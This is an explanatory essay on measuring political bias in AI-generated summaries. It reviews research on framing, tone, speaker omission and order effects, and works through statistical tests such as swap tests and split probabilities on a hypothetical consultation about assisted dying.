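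Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. During peer review, the researchers added two models from 2025, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. Qwen changed the tone of 45.9% of the news interviews and 27.8% of the reviews, while Gemma changed the tone of 41.9% and 26.5%. Including them raised the overall average to 26.42%. Both models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. We also can't tell from a total alone whether the extra changes come from a lean, random variation or mistakes by the judge.

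Trying to lower such a total can even make summaries lean one way. One method Alessa and colleagues tested makes a model less likely to choose negative words. It gave Llama 3 8B its lowest rate of tone changes on reviews, 13.6% instead of 14.5%. But discouraging negative words could tilt summaries towards praise, which wouldn't show up in a count that ignores direction.

### Framing that favours nobody in particular

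Tone is one part of framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing of any kind in 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, which were asked to summarise BBC News articles in one sentence each. A jury of three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the article through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using loaded words, assigning blame or emphasising some facts over others.

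Pastorino and Moosavi argue that the usual tests of a summary, such as factual accuracy, coherence and coverage, miss the impression it leaves. In one of their examples, the human-written summary reports a study's finding that South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat, while a system's summary of the same article describes "a growing scandal". Both can be compatible with the facts, but they leave quite different impressions. Their argument is sound, and it also applies to the claim-by-claim check.

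But a framed summary isn't necessarily biased. By the same measure, about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of those about health and science. Counting framing as bias would mean that more than half of the BBC's one-sentence summaries of political news were biased. It is more likely that anyone who has to describe a political story in one sentence must decide what it is about.

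The human figure is a useful baseline. Nearly all the larger models framed political news more often than people did. If a model had a rate of 60%, it would be framing political stories seven percentage points more often than the human writers, which is a much weaker claim than "60% biased". Even that extra framing might not favour anyone, because the label records only whether a summary is framed, not whom the framing helps. "A growing scandal" might hurt meat companies, food inspectors or the government, or just make the story sound more exciting.

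A low rate isn't always a good sign either. The smaller systems often scored below the human baseline, and Pastorino and Moosavi think this was often because the systems' summaries were too poor to express a clear interpretation.

The way the researchers corrected the jury's mistakes also affects the rates. An expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert when unsure. Of the summaries that the jury called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%, but they also saw framing in 16.3% of those that the jury had passed. The researchers applied these figures to every system:

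framing rate = 0.778 × share the jury flagged + 0.163 × share the jury passed

This is sensible for an average over all the systems, but it keeps every individual rate between 16.3% and 77.8%. A system that never framed anything, and whose summaries the jury always passed, would still get a rate of 16.3%. A rate of 53% means that the jury flagged about 60% of the summaries.

In Pastorino and Moosavi's study, Cohen's kappa for the agreement between the experts and the jury of models was 0.616, almost the same as for the two human readers in Kim and colleagues' study of book summaries. But agreement between people and models doesn't show how often two experts working separately would agree that a summary is framed. If experts often disagree, another expert's labels could have produced quite different rates.

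A longer summary also gives checkers more sentences to object to. Pastorino and Moosavi found a weak correlation, 0.19, between the length of a text and whether it was framed. Suppose checkers object to 5% of sentences, at random and without favouring either side, and flag any summary with at least one objection. They would flag 5% of one-sentence summaries but about 40% of ten-sentence ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Consultation summaries often run to several pages, so nearly all of them could look biased under this rule.

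Pastorino and Moosavi took their summaries from two 2024 collections, so the rates don't describe current systems. The systems they covered go back to GPT-2.

A model asked to supply the missing direction by judging which side a summary favours may get it wrong. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Suppose a model with this habit judges 100 balanced summaries and marks 20 as left-leaning and none as right-leaning. Its errors would make the summariser appear to have a clear left lean.

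### When both sides feel wronged

People who judge bias have a different weakness. In September 1982, militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued fiercely over how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre.

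| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 68 | 49 | 27 |
| Rating of the coverage (1 = strongly biased against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in its favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they thought favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they thought unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to become more negative about Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

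Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, which researchers now call the *hostile media effect*. Vallone and colleagues found two causes. First, partisans have different ideas of what fair coverage would contain. Someone convinced that the evidence favours their side will think a broadcast that treats both cases equally is biased towards the other. Second, the two sides perceived or remembered different content, since their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references differed.

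These causes roughly match the difference between framing choices and fidelity errors. A researcher could count the references on the tapes, although deciding which were favourable would take some judgement, but counting could not establish how much attention a fair broadcast should have paid to Israel's role.

The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was fair. The neutral students' average of 3.8 was closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating than to the pro-Arab students', so the broadcasts may have leaned somewhat against Israel. A department that gets complaints from both sides about a summary can't conclude that it is balanced.

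Bias scores built from users' ratings can easily exaggerate bias. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents of assisted dying read the same summary, and 30 people on each side call it biased against them. A score that only counts complaints would show that 60% of readers found the summary biased, even though the complaints in each direction cancel out, as with Model A.

Averaging the ratings instead of counting complaints introduces another problem, because the result depends on who took part. If the 95 partisans in the Beirut study each count equally, their average rating is 4.0, which suggests some bias against Israel. If the two sides count equally, the average is 4.8, which is close to fair. The broadcasts and ratings are the same in both cases, and the averages differ only because the researchers recruited more pro-Israeli students.

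People seem to show this effect only when they feel strongly about the subject. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues ran several small studies with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election. Few of the participants still cared much about the election, and the studies found no general tendency to see hostile bias. In the Beirut study, partisans who knew more about the crisis perceived more bias. People who answer a consultation usually care about the subject and often know a lot about it, so the effect probably influences their ratings more than those of paid raters with no stake in the outcome.

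### When both sides see the same slant

Ratings can still contain useful evidence of bias, especially when opposed partisans agree. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing anonymised answers head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford University's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

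The hostile media effect can't easily explain this agreement. If Democrats had reacted like the partisans in the Beirut study, they would have thought the answers favoured Republicans. The companies' reputations are also an unlikely explanation, because the answers were anonymous. The agreement is decent evidence that the models leaned in one direction, at least as Americans in 2025 understood left and right.

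The study is weaker evidence about summaries because the models were answering questions, so the raters had no source statements to check. An answer could seem left-leaning because it misreported a conservative argument, put liberal arguments first, or took a side. A rating of overall slant combines all of these, as a combined score does for summaries. The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. This suggests much of the slant came from how the models presented the issues, although we can't tell from the ratings whether the claims in the answers also changed.

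According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a later round of the ratings covered major models released by late summer 2025, so it also predates the leading models of 2026.

A department that asks people to rate a summary should record which side each person is on and publish the two sides' ratings separately. If supporters and opponents of assisted dying both think a summary favours the opponents, the department has a good reason to test the model for bias. If each side thinks the summary favours the other, the ratings can't establish whether it is biased, and someone has to compare the disputed sentences with what the participants wrote.

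## How does counting both together hide bias?

Suppose the department tests Model B on the same 100 debates. Checkers again flag 30 summaries, but this time 12 of the flags are for fidelity errors, and 11 of those errors harm the opponents.

| Reason for the flag | Favours supporters | Favours opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing choice | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Fidelity error | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Either | 20 | 10 | 30 |

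Model B's combined score is 30%, the same as Model A's, although Model A made only two errors, one against each side. A department that compared the models on this score alone would have no reason to avoid Model B.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 12 errors. If each error were equally likely to harm either side, the 12 could fall in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. All 12 harm the opponents in one of these ways, and exactly 11 do in another 12. The same is true for the supporters, so the probability of a split of 11 to 1 or worse is:

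2 × (1 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.006

Recording which side each flag favours helps only a little if the framing flags stay in the count. The total then splits 20 to 10, and a model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Stricter checkers would make the bias harder to see. If they raised 60 framing flags, 30 in each direction, the total would split 41 to 31, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

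The combined score can also improve while the bias stays the same. Suppose the developer cuts Model B's framing flags from 18 to 8, still evenly divided. The score falls to 20%, so Model B looks fairer than Model A, but it still makes 11 errors against the opponents.

A probability of 0.006 isn't proof of bias. If a department tested 20 unbiased models and each made 12 errors, there would be a 12% chance that at least one showed a split this uneven. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but one bad habit, such as misreading "only if", could cause several of them. If opponents attached more conditions to their views, that habit would harm them more often even if the model had no preference between the sides. Opponents would still be treated worse, but the developer would need to correct how the model reads conditions rather than a political bias.

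### Scoring each speaker separately

In real summaries, one large fault can hide a smaller bias. Cunningham and colleagues found an example in their study of 50 European Parliament debates, which included 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

Each model used four methods. The first was a plain request for a summary, and the second added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. In the third, the model summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined the results. In the fourth, the model also merged all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the final text. The models did this with both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript, producing 2,000 summaries (50 × 5 × 4 × 2).

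The researchers scored how well a summary represented each speaker in three steps:

1. A separate model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and extracts everything it attributes to that speaker.
2. BERTScore compares the extract with the original speech. Precision measures how much of the extract has a close match in the speech, and recall measures how much of the speech has a close match in the extract.
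3. An F1 score combines the two.

Low precision suggests that the summary attributes views to the speaker that they didn't express, while low recall suggests that it leaves out much of what they said. The researchers used the two to measure what Steen and Markert had called hallucination bias and inclusion bias, respectively.

Their doughnut example shows why they scored speakers separately. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it's a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

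| Summary | BERTScore for the whole text | Average BERTScore for each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Swapping two opinions leaves nearly all the words in place, so the whole-text score stays high. An accurate paraphrase scores lower because it changes the words. This problem was more severe with ROUGE-2, which gave the swapped version 0.58 and the paraphrase 0.07.

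Scoring each speaker separately puts the paraphrase above the swapped version, but only by 0.06. The swapped version gets almost the same score as the one that only omits Ringo, although the swapped version contains false statements. So even with a good combined score, a checker needs precision and recall to identify which fault occurred.

The method depends on Qwen3 extracting the right material. Three experts checked its extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The researchers also had four models reconstruct 147 speeches from the summaries, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74 or higher between every pair of models. The choice of extracting model therefore probably didn't determine the results.

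### Speaking order and party

When someone spoke affected their score more than their language did, and in some models it was strong enough to hide differences between parties. The researchers fitted this curve to the scores from each model's plain summaries:

logit(score) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

Here *x* runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end, and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*². Halfway through a debate, this equals −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The table gives predicted scores calculated the same way for all five models, with the plain request and with the fourth method.

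| Model | Plain: start | Plain: middle | Plain: end | Fourth method: start | Fourth method: middle | Fourth method: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

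With a plain request, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. The fourth method made the scores more even in every model, but in the Claude models this was partly because it represented the early speakers less well.

The instruction to give equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias in any model. With GPT-5, it also made the summaries worse, lowering the predicted score at the start of a debate from 0.50 to about 0.32. A department can't assume a summary is even-handed just because someone asked the model to be fair.

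The tests on short comments and news articles found little or no effect of order, but they didn't check whether each named person appeared, so they may not conflict with these results. If a model skips one comment in a consultation, the summary may still cover its point through a similar comment. But if the model skips a member of parliament, that member gets no credit, even when the summary includes a colleague who made the same point.

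After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better. Phi-4 showed the same gap only with the methods that worked in stages. In its plain summaries, speakers in the middle of a debate had a predicted score of 0.08, so there was little room for one party to score lower than another. Someone who tested only those summaries would have found no party bias.

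Model B's errors are lopsided, but its framing flags are evenly divided, so counting the two together makes the imbalance look smaller. Phi-4 left out so many people that there was too little left to compare. The researchers concluded that the order effect had been hiding the party gap. The methods that work in stages could also have created some of the gap, for example if merging the arguments favoured certain parties. The low scores from plain summaries make this hard to rule out.

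The left-of-centre parties' advantage was mainly in recall. Precision and recall can differ this way because they measure different faults. Ri and colleagues also found that coverage measures were poor at detecting unfaithful content, and faithfulness measures were poor at detecting omissions.

### Misrepresentation that the scores could miss

The finding that the party gap came from omissions is less secure than it looks, because of how the researchers scored speakers left out of a summary. BERTScore software normally gives an empty extract a precision of zero, as if the summary had misrepresented the speaker. The researchers changed this to a perfect 1, since a summary that leaves a speaker out attributes nothing false to them.

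That makes sense for one speaker but can distort a party's average. Suppose two parties have ten speakers each. A summary includes all ten from the first party, with an average precision of 0.8, but only five from the second, with an average precision of 0.6.

| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers included | 10 | 5 |
| Average precision of those included | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average precision, counting omitted speakers as 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

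In the last row, the summary appears to report both parties equally accurately, but it misreported the second party more when it mentioned them. An analyst can avoid this problem by averaging precision over only the speakers who appear in the summary and reporting separately how many are missing.

BERTScore is also weak at detecting reversed stances. A summary stating that John "strongly opposes the proposal to spend more money on doughnuts" would reverse his position by changing a single word. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several experiments in which BERTScore and similar measures gave high scores to negated sentences. These measures rely on language models that give too little weight to the word "not". In the paper's example, a related measure, BLEURT-20, gave a negated sentence a score of 0.67.

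In *FactSim*, Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026) found the same weakness using four short opinions about a car. "The car is not good, it is not fast at all" means much the same as "The car is bad, it is slow". But both BERTScore and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, scored the first sentence as more similar to "The car is good, it is very fast".

FactSim has a model reduce each opinion to pairs of words, such as "car, slow", and compares the pairs. This works for simple product reviews, but participant 12 supports assisted dying only if the government funds hospice care first, and that wouldn't fit into two words. The final FactSim score also combines coverage and consistency into a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. A summary with 0.9 for coverage and 0.6 for consistency gets 0.72, and so does one with 0.6 for coverage and 0.9 for consistency, although the first says too much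 that the reviews don't support and the second leaves too much out.

The Parliament study is therefore good evidence that the Claude models left out less of what left-of-centre speakers said. It is weaker evidence that the models reversed each party's positions equally often, because the measure might have missed many of the reversals.

Another limitation is that the debates date from 2005 and 2006. The researchers needed official translations, which the Parliament stopped providing after its 2004 to 2009 term. The parties and issues have changed since then, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Members of parliament also give prepared speeches under their own names, while people who answer consultations may write a few lines anonymously. The party gap may therefore be a different size in a consultation.

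### Summaries that favour the proposal

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), including part of the same team, later tried measuring arguments instead of words in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. They used European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008 about resolutions with numbered paragraphs. Each paragraph starts with a strength of 0.5. Arguments for it move the strength towards 1, arguments against it towards 0, and other arguments can strengthen or weaken those arguments. The researchers calculated the strengths once from the transcript and again from the summary.

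The reported results cover two debates, each summarised by a Claude Sonnet model and a Claude Haiku model. The four summaries had almost equal BERTScores, between 0.82 and 0.84. But in the second debate, seven sample paragraphs had strengths of 0.47 to 0.60 in the transcript and 0.82 to 1.00 in Haiku's summary. Members had disagreed about these paragraphs, but a reader of the summary would think nearly everyone supported them.

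One paragraph called for the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The researchers traced the difference to the arguments each summary kept. Haiku's summary had three sentences for the paragraph and one against it, while Sonnet's had five for and six against.

Between 19% and 53% of the paragraphs kept the same balance of support in the summaries. These figures make the summaries look worse than they are, because a paragraph that moves from exactly 0.5 to 0.52 counts as a failure. The classification of arguments was also rough. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did it, had matched the experts' labels only 68% of the time in an earlier test. The experts agreed with each other on 76.6% of the pairs they labelled.

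The results come from only two debates, so they can't establish how often models favour the proposal under discussion. They do show that a department relying only on BERTScore would have no warning that Haiku's summary had left out most of the opposition. In a consultation, this kind of omission would favour the government, which usually wrote the proposal.

### Equal accuracy with unequal softening

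News summaries can show the opposite pattern to Model B's, with errors spread evenly but changes of tone mostly affecting one side. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, measured accuracy and slant separately. They used the summarising tools in three web browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political news articles. One model checked each summary sentence against the article, and another rated the political slant of both the article and the summary.

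| Browser | Sentences the article supported | Left-leaning articles made more neutral | Right-leaning articles made more neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% |

Edge was the most accurate of the three browsers, and about equally accurate for articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. It was also the only one that softened right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones, with a gap of 19 percentage points. A person choosing a browser by accuracy would therefore pick the one with the largest imbalance in tone. The average for the three browsers hides most of this imbalance, because together they softened 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, a gap of five points.

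Xia and colleagues suggest that softer summaries may benefit readers by making news less partisan. But if a tool softens one side's articles more than the other's, its users will see the other side's case closer to its original strength. The exact size of this difference in softening is uncertain, because the model that rated slant matched human labels on only 80% of a sample of 100 texts.

All three browsers also softened pro-Republican articles more often than anti-Republican ones (41.2% versus 22.6% on average). After reading examples, the researchers thought this might reflect differences in how the original articles expressed support and hostility. If so, the gap isn't good evidence that the tools prefer one party.

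Equal accuracy across outlets doesn't prove that the errors were politically balanced either. On average, 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article. The summaries that people checked had about ten sentences each, which would mean roughly one contradiction per four summaries. These contradictions could be equally common in summaries of left-wing and right-wing outlets and still mostly harm Republicans. A department has to record whom each error harms, not just which source was summarized. Model B's 12 errors might be spread evenly over debates about health, transport and housing, but 11 of them would still harm the opponents.

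### When checkers mistake errors for framing

Separate counts of errors and contestable choices can reveal a bias only if checkers put each fault in the right count. If they marked five of Model B's 11 errors against opponents as problems of emphasis or tone, only six would be counted as errors.

| | Favours supporters | Favours opponents | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
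| Fidelity errors, correctly filed | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Fidelity errors, after five are misfiled | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Framing flags, after five are misfiled | 14 | 9 | 0.40 |

Neither count now looks unusual, and the department might conclude that Model B has no serious bias.

*AdvSumm* encountered this kind of mix-up. Its method trains a model to produce a good summary even when its internal representation of the article is slightly altered in the way most likely to spoil the summary. This was intended to make the model rely less on biased associations. To test the method for political framing, the paper used news stories covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

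They measured framing with a list of words rated for emotional arousal. Each summary's score was the sum of the ratings for its positive and negative words. For Flan-T5, a small model, the training reduced the average score from 3.26 to 0.84. The summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell from 44.81 to 41.07.

The researchers found that most of the problems in the remaining biased summaries came from hallucination. One source article described a gunman who killed two people at a Texas church before a member of the security team shot him dead. The model added that the gunman had wounded three others, which the article didn't mention.

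A score based on emotional words measures only the tone of that sentence. Someone who relied on the score might ask the model for calmer language, and the model could then write "three others were hurt". The score might improve, but the three injured people would still be invented.

The measure also missed some framing. A model gave a story the headline "Trump to End DACA", referring to a programme that protects some young undocumented immigrants from deportation. The neutral version's headline was "Reports Say DACA Is Over". The model's version had a positive arousal score of zero based on the word list, which the researchers considered clearly wrong given the headline.

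*AdvSumm* offers limited evidence. It doesn't report how many of the biased summaries contained hallucinations, and the two models it used are much older and smaller than current systems. But the same confusion could easily arise with human checkers. Raters in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* judged neutrality partly by whether a summary kept a balanced stance. If a summary of the assisted dying consultation wrongly presented participant 12 as an opponent, a rater might lower its neutrality score for giving opponents too much weight, without noticing or recording that it had reversed the participant's position.

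### When people excuse errors as editorial choices

A department may also identify the sentence a complaint is about, but dismiss the complaint as a matter of taste. For example, Participant 12 could object to "One more opposed it because the government should fund hospice care first". An official might reply that the summary simply grouped people by whether they would change the law now.

That grouping would be a legitimate choice, but the sentence doesn't include the word "now", so the official is defending a sentence the model could have written but didn't.

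Haiku's summary of the European Parliament debate said, "The consensus seemed to be that Europe must invest in education, research, innovation", and added that Europe needed flexible yet regulated markets. Sonnet's summary of the same debate describes one member criticising the call for more flexible markets and another arguing that money spent by politicians is nearly always wasted. Here too, someone could defend the claim of consensus as a writer's impression of the general mood, but if the transcript confirms those objections, there was no consensus on the whole list, and "seemed" doesn't make the claim a framing choice.

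Calling an error minor can also excuse it. Xia and colleagues found that most inaccuracies in the browsers' summaries came from imprecise wording or added background that was usually true, and that many contradictions were small, such as a plural in place of a singular. That is reassuring for someone reading the news. But in a consultation summary, writing "Participants wanted the government to fund hospice care first" when only one participant did would present one person's view as a group's. Added background would be a fabrication even if it were true, because an official would take it as something the public had said.

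Officials can make these excuses in good faith. Of opponents' 20 possible complaints about Model B, nine are about framing, and an official can fairly answer each of those nine that another writer might have chosen differently. After giving that answer several times, the official may give it again when an opponent complains about a reversed stance.

One way to test the excuse is to write down the alternative the official calls equally acceptable. If the dispute is about order, both versions can be true, because listing the supporters second doesn't change any of the twelve statements. But "participant 12 supports assisted dying on a condition" and "participant 12 opposes assisted dying" can't both be accurate reports of the same answer. If the source statements support only the alternative, the original sentence is an error and belongs in the fidelity count, even if it seems small.

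## How can bias be shown in a choice with no right answer?

The twelve statements on assisted dying don't determine which side a summary should mention first, so a single summary that opens with the supporters can't prove bias. But if the model opens with the supporters in nearly every summary it writes, this is evidence of bias, even though each summary is acceptable on its own. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of slant in chatbots' answers, calls such choices "individually defensible" and the resulting bias "only detectable in aggregate".

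### Counting across many summaries

Suppose a department gives a model 40 consultations, each with equal numbers for and against a proposal, and shuffles the responses every time. The supporters come first in 29 of the 40 summaries. If the model had no preference, this count would behave like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. Writing C(40, *k*) for the number of ways to get exactly *k* heads, the probability of at least 29 is:

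[C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.003

The opponents could just as easily have come first 29 times, so the two-sided probability is about 0.006. Chance is a poor explanation.

Seven out of ten is nearly the same proportion, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 34% of the time. Small tests also often miss real leans. If a model put supporters first 70% of the time, a test with ten summaries would give a probability below 0.05 only about 15% of the time, compared with about 70% of the time for a test with 40.

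The department has to decide what to count before it looks at the summaries. If it checks 20 unrelated features, such as order, quotations and headings, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 even if the model has no lean. Forty summaries of the assisted dying consultation can show a lean on that topic, but not on housing or transport.

### Shuffling the responses

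A model might follow the order of its input. The department puts all the supporters' responses first in the file in 20 runs and all the opponents' responses first in the other 20. The table below shows how many summaries open with the supporters.

| Model | Supporters at the top of the file | Opponents at the top of the file | All 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input order | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
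| Favours supporters | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 29 |

If the department always listed the "yes" answers first, the copying model would open with the supporters every time and look extremely biased, even though the slant came from the department's file.

Researchers disagree about how much input order matters. The Claude models favoured early speakers in the European Parliament debates, while the studies of short comments and news articles found little or no effect. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested the effect of order with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article for abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six orders, so each article appeared twice in each position.

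The summaries were closer to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore. An article supporting abortion rights scored 0.038 higher when placed first than when placed second, and 0.028 higher than when placed third. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for opposing ones. ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences, and SummaC showed no significant effect. The effect is small, and this is only one model and one topic. But shuffling the articles takes almost no effort, and a department that skips it can't tell whether a model favors one side or whichever article comes first.

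### Exchanging the majority

Shuffling won't help if supporters outnumber opponents in most of the consultations, because a model that always opens with the commonest view would then open with supporters most of the time. The department can check for this with a *swap test*, which exchanges one thing, such as the sides, the names or the input order, and holds the rest fixed:

1. Draw 30 supporters' responses and 10 opponents' responses from a large consultation, and have the model summarise them.
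2. Draw 10 supporters' responses and 30 opponents' responses, and have the model summarise those.
3. Repeat with fresh draws, then compare how the model treats each side when it has 30 people and when it has 10.

The department can check a model for bias without first deciding whether a majority deserves more space. A model that gives 30 supporters three-quarters of the summary should give 30 opponents the same share, and a model that gives the sides equal space should do so whichever side has the majority.

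Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, used this design on sets of 20 political tweets. They made 100 sets for each of three mixes: half left-leaning, three-quarters left-leaning and one-quarter left-leaning. A classifier then labelled each sentence of the summaries as left or right. Their bias score looks complicated, but with only two sides it reduces to a subtraction:

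bias = left-leaning share of the tweets − left-leaning share of the summary

A negative score means the summary contains too much left-leaning material. Working backwards from the published scores gives the left-leaning share of the summaries for three of the nine models.

| Left-leaning share of the tweets | BART Base | T5 Large | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| 75% | 63% | 63% | 78% |
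| 25% | 48% | 52% | 54% |

When three-quarters of the tweets leaned right, all nine models overrepresented the left, and more than half of GPT-2 Large's summary content leaned left. With balanced input, GPT-2 Large looked perfectly fair.

Some of this is flattening, a tendency to make any majority look smaller. BART Base understated a left-leaning majority by 12 percentage points and a right-leaning one by 23. A model that only flattened would understate both by the same amount. If errors toward the left count as positive and errors toward the right as negative, averaging the two cancels the flattening and leaves a leftward lean of about 5 points for BART Base and 16 for GPT-2 Large.

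These models date from 2019 and 2020, so the numbers don't describe current ones. The pattern could also come from the classifier. It was right about 92% of the time on tweets, but if it tended to label bland sentences as left-leaning, even a fair model would show the same pattern.

### Exchanging the names

Swapping names allows a stricter comparison, because everything else in the text stays the same. Steen and Markert used their gender-swapped news articles to measure representation bias. They compared summaries of all-male and all-female versions of the same article, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral markers so that these wouldn't give the answer away. If a summary was more similar on average to the others from its own gender's versions than to those from the other gender's, it counted as distinguishable. The score was:

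representation bias = 2 × share of summaries that were distinguishable − 1

Guessing would produce a score of 0, and a score of 1 means that gender always made the summaries distinguishable. An older system, BART trained on BBC summaries, scored 0.24, which means that 62% of its summaries were distinguishable. The Llama 2 chat models scored between 0.04 and 0.09, or 52% to 55%. When the researchers instead swapped names associated with Black and white Americans, the Llama models scored no more than 0.04.

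The score can detect a difference between summaries, but not whether the difference is harmful. To find out how BART's summaries differed, Steen and Markert first compared their quality, which was about the same for men and women. They then read the most distinguishable summaries and noticed that BART tended to describe women's appointments as firsts, which the quality comparison had not shown.

Politicians' names are harder to swap cleanly. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) took 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each name with another president's and ran four summarisers on both versions. The three that write new sentences mentioned Trump's name less often than the name that replaced it, and were less likely to use the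 word "administration" in summaries about him.

Zhou and Tan decline to call the summaries "anti-Trump". That caution is right, because differences between summaries can reflect facts the systems associate with a name rather than political bias. For example, most of the systems associated Biden with the title "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, which was out of date but hardly partisan. With so many articles, even a tiny difference would also be statistically significant, and the paper's tables give the direction and significance of the differences but not their size.

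A department can try the same thing with its respondents' labels. It could attribute participant 10's statement to a doctor in one run and a priest in another, and see whether the statement gets less space or weaker wording in either summary. If the same words are "a clinical concern" from the doctor and "a fear" from the priest, the content can't explain the difference.

### Comparing the model with people

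Even the coin-toss calculation assumes that a summariser with no lean would open with each side half the time. English speakers say "for and against" and "pros and cons", so many people might describe a proposal's supporters first out of habit. If human writers did this 70% of the time, they would open with the supporters in 28 of 40 summaries on average, and the model's 29 would be unremarkable.

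Reversing the question can distinguish this habit from a political lean. If the consultation had asked "Should the law continue to ban assisted dying?", opponents of assisted dying would have answered yes. The department can reword the responses to match this question and run the test again. A model that always starts with "yes" will open with the opponents, while a model that favours assisted dying will still open with its supporters.

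Another approach is to compare the model's summaries with summaries written by people from both camps. For example, 20 supporters and 20 opponents could each write what they consider a fair 120-word summary of the twelve statements, and someone could then check these for fidelity errors. Suppose the supporters use 35 to 50 words for the opponents' reasons, and the opponents use 45 to 65. If the model uses 47 words, its summary is within both ranges. If it consistently uses 38, its summaries are within only the supporters' range, and if it uses 20, its summary is outside both.

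This comparison needs a lot of people, and it is weak if the two camps' ranges overlap almost completely. Phan and colleagues trained a model with a related method that takes fewer resources. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning text. A judge placed the trained model's responses on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the midpoint of 3 earned the highest reward. The researchers acknowledge that if one text is more extreme than the other, the midpoint moves and the model learns the wrong balance. They suggest trying texts that people have written and labelled.

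### How AI companies test for political bias

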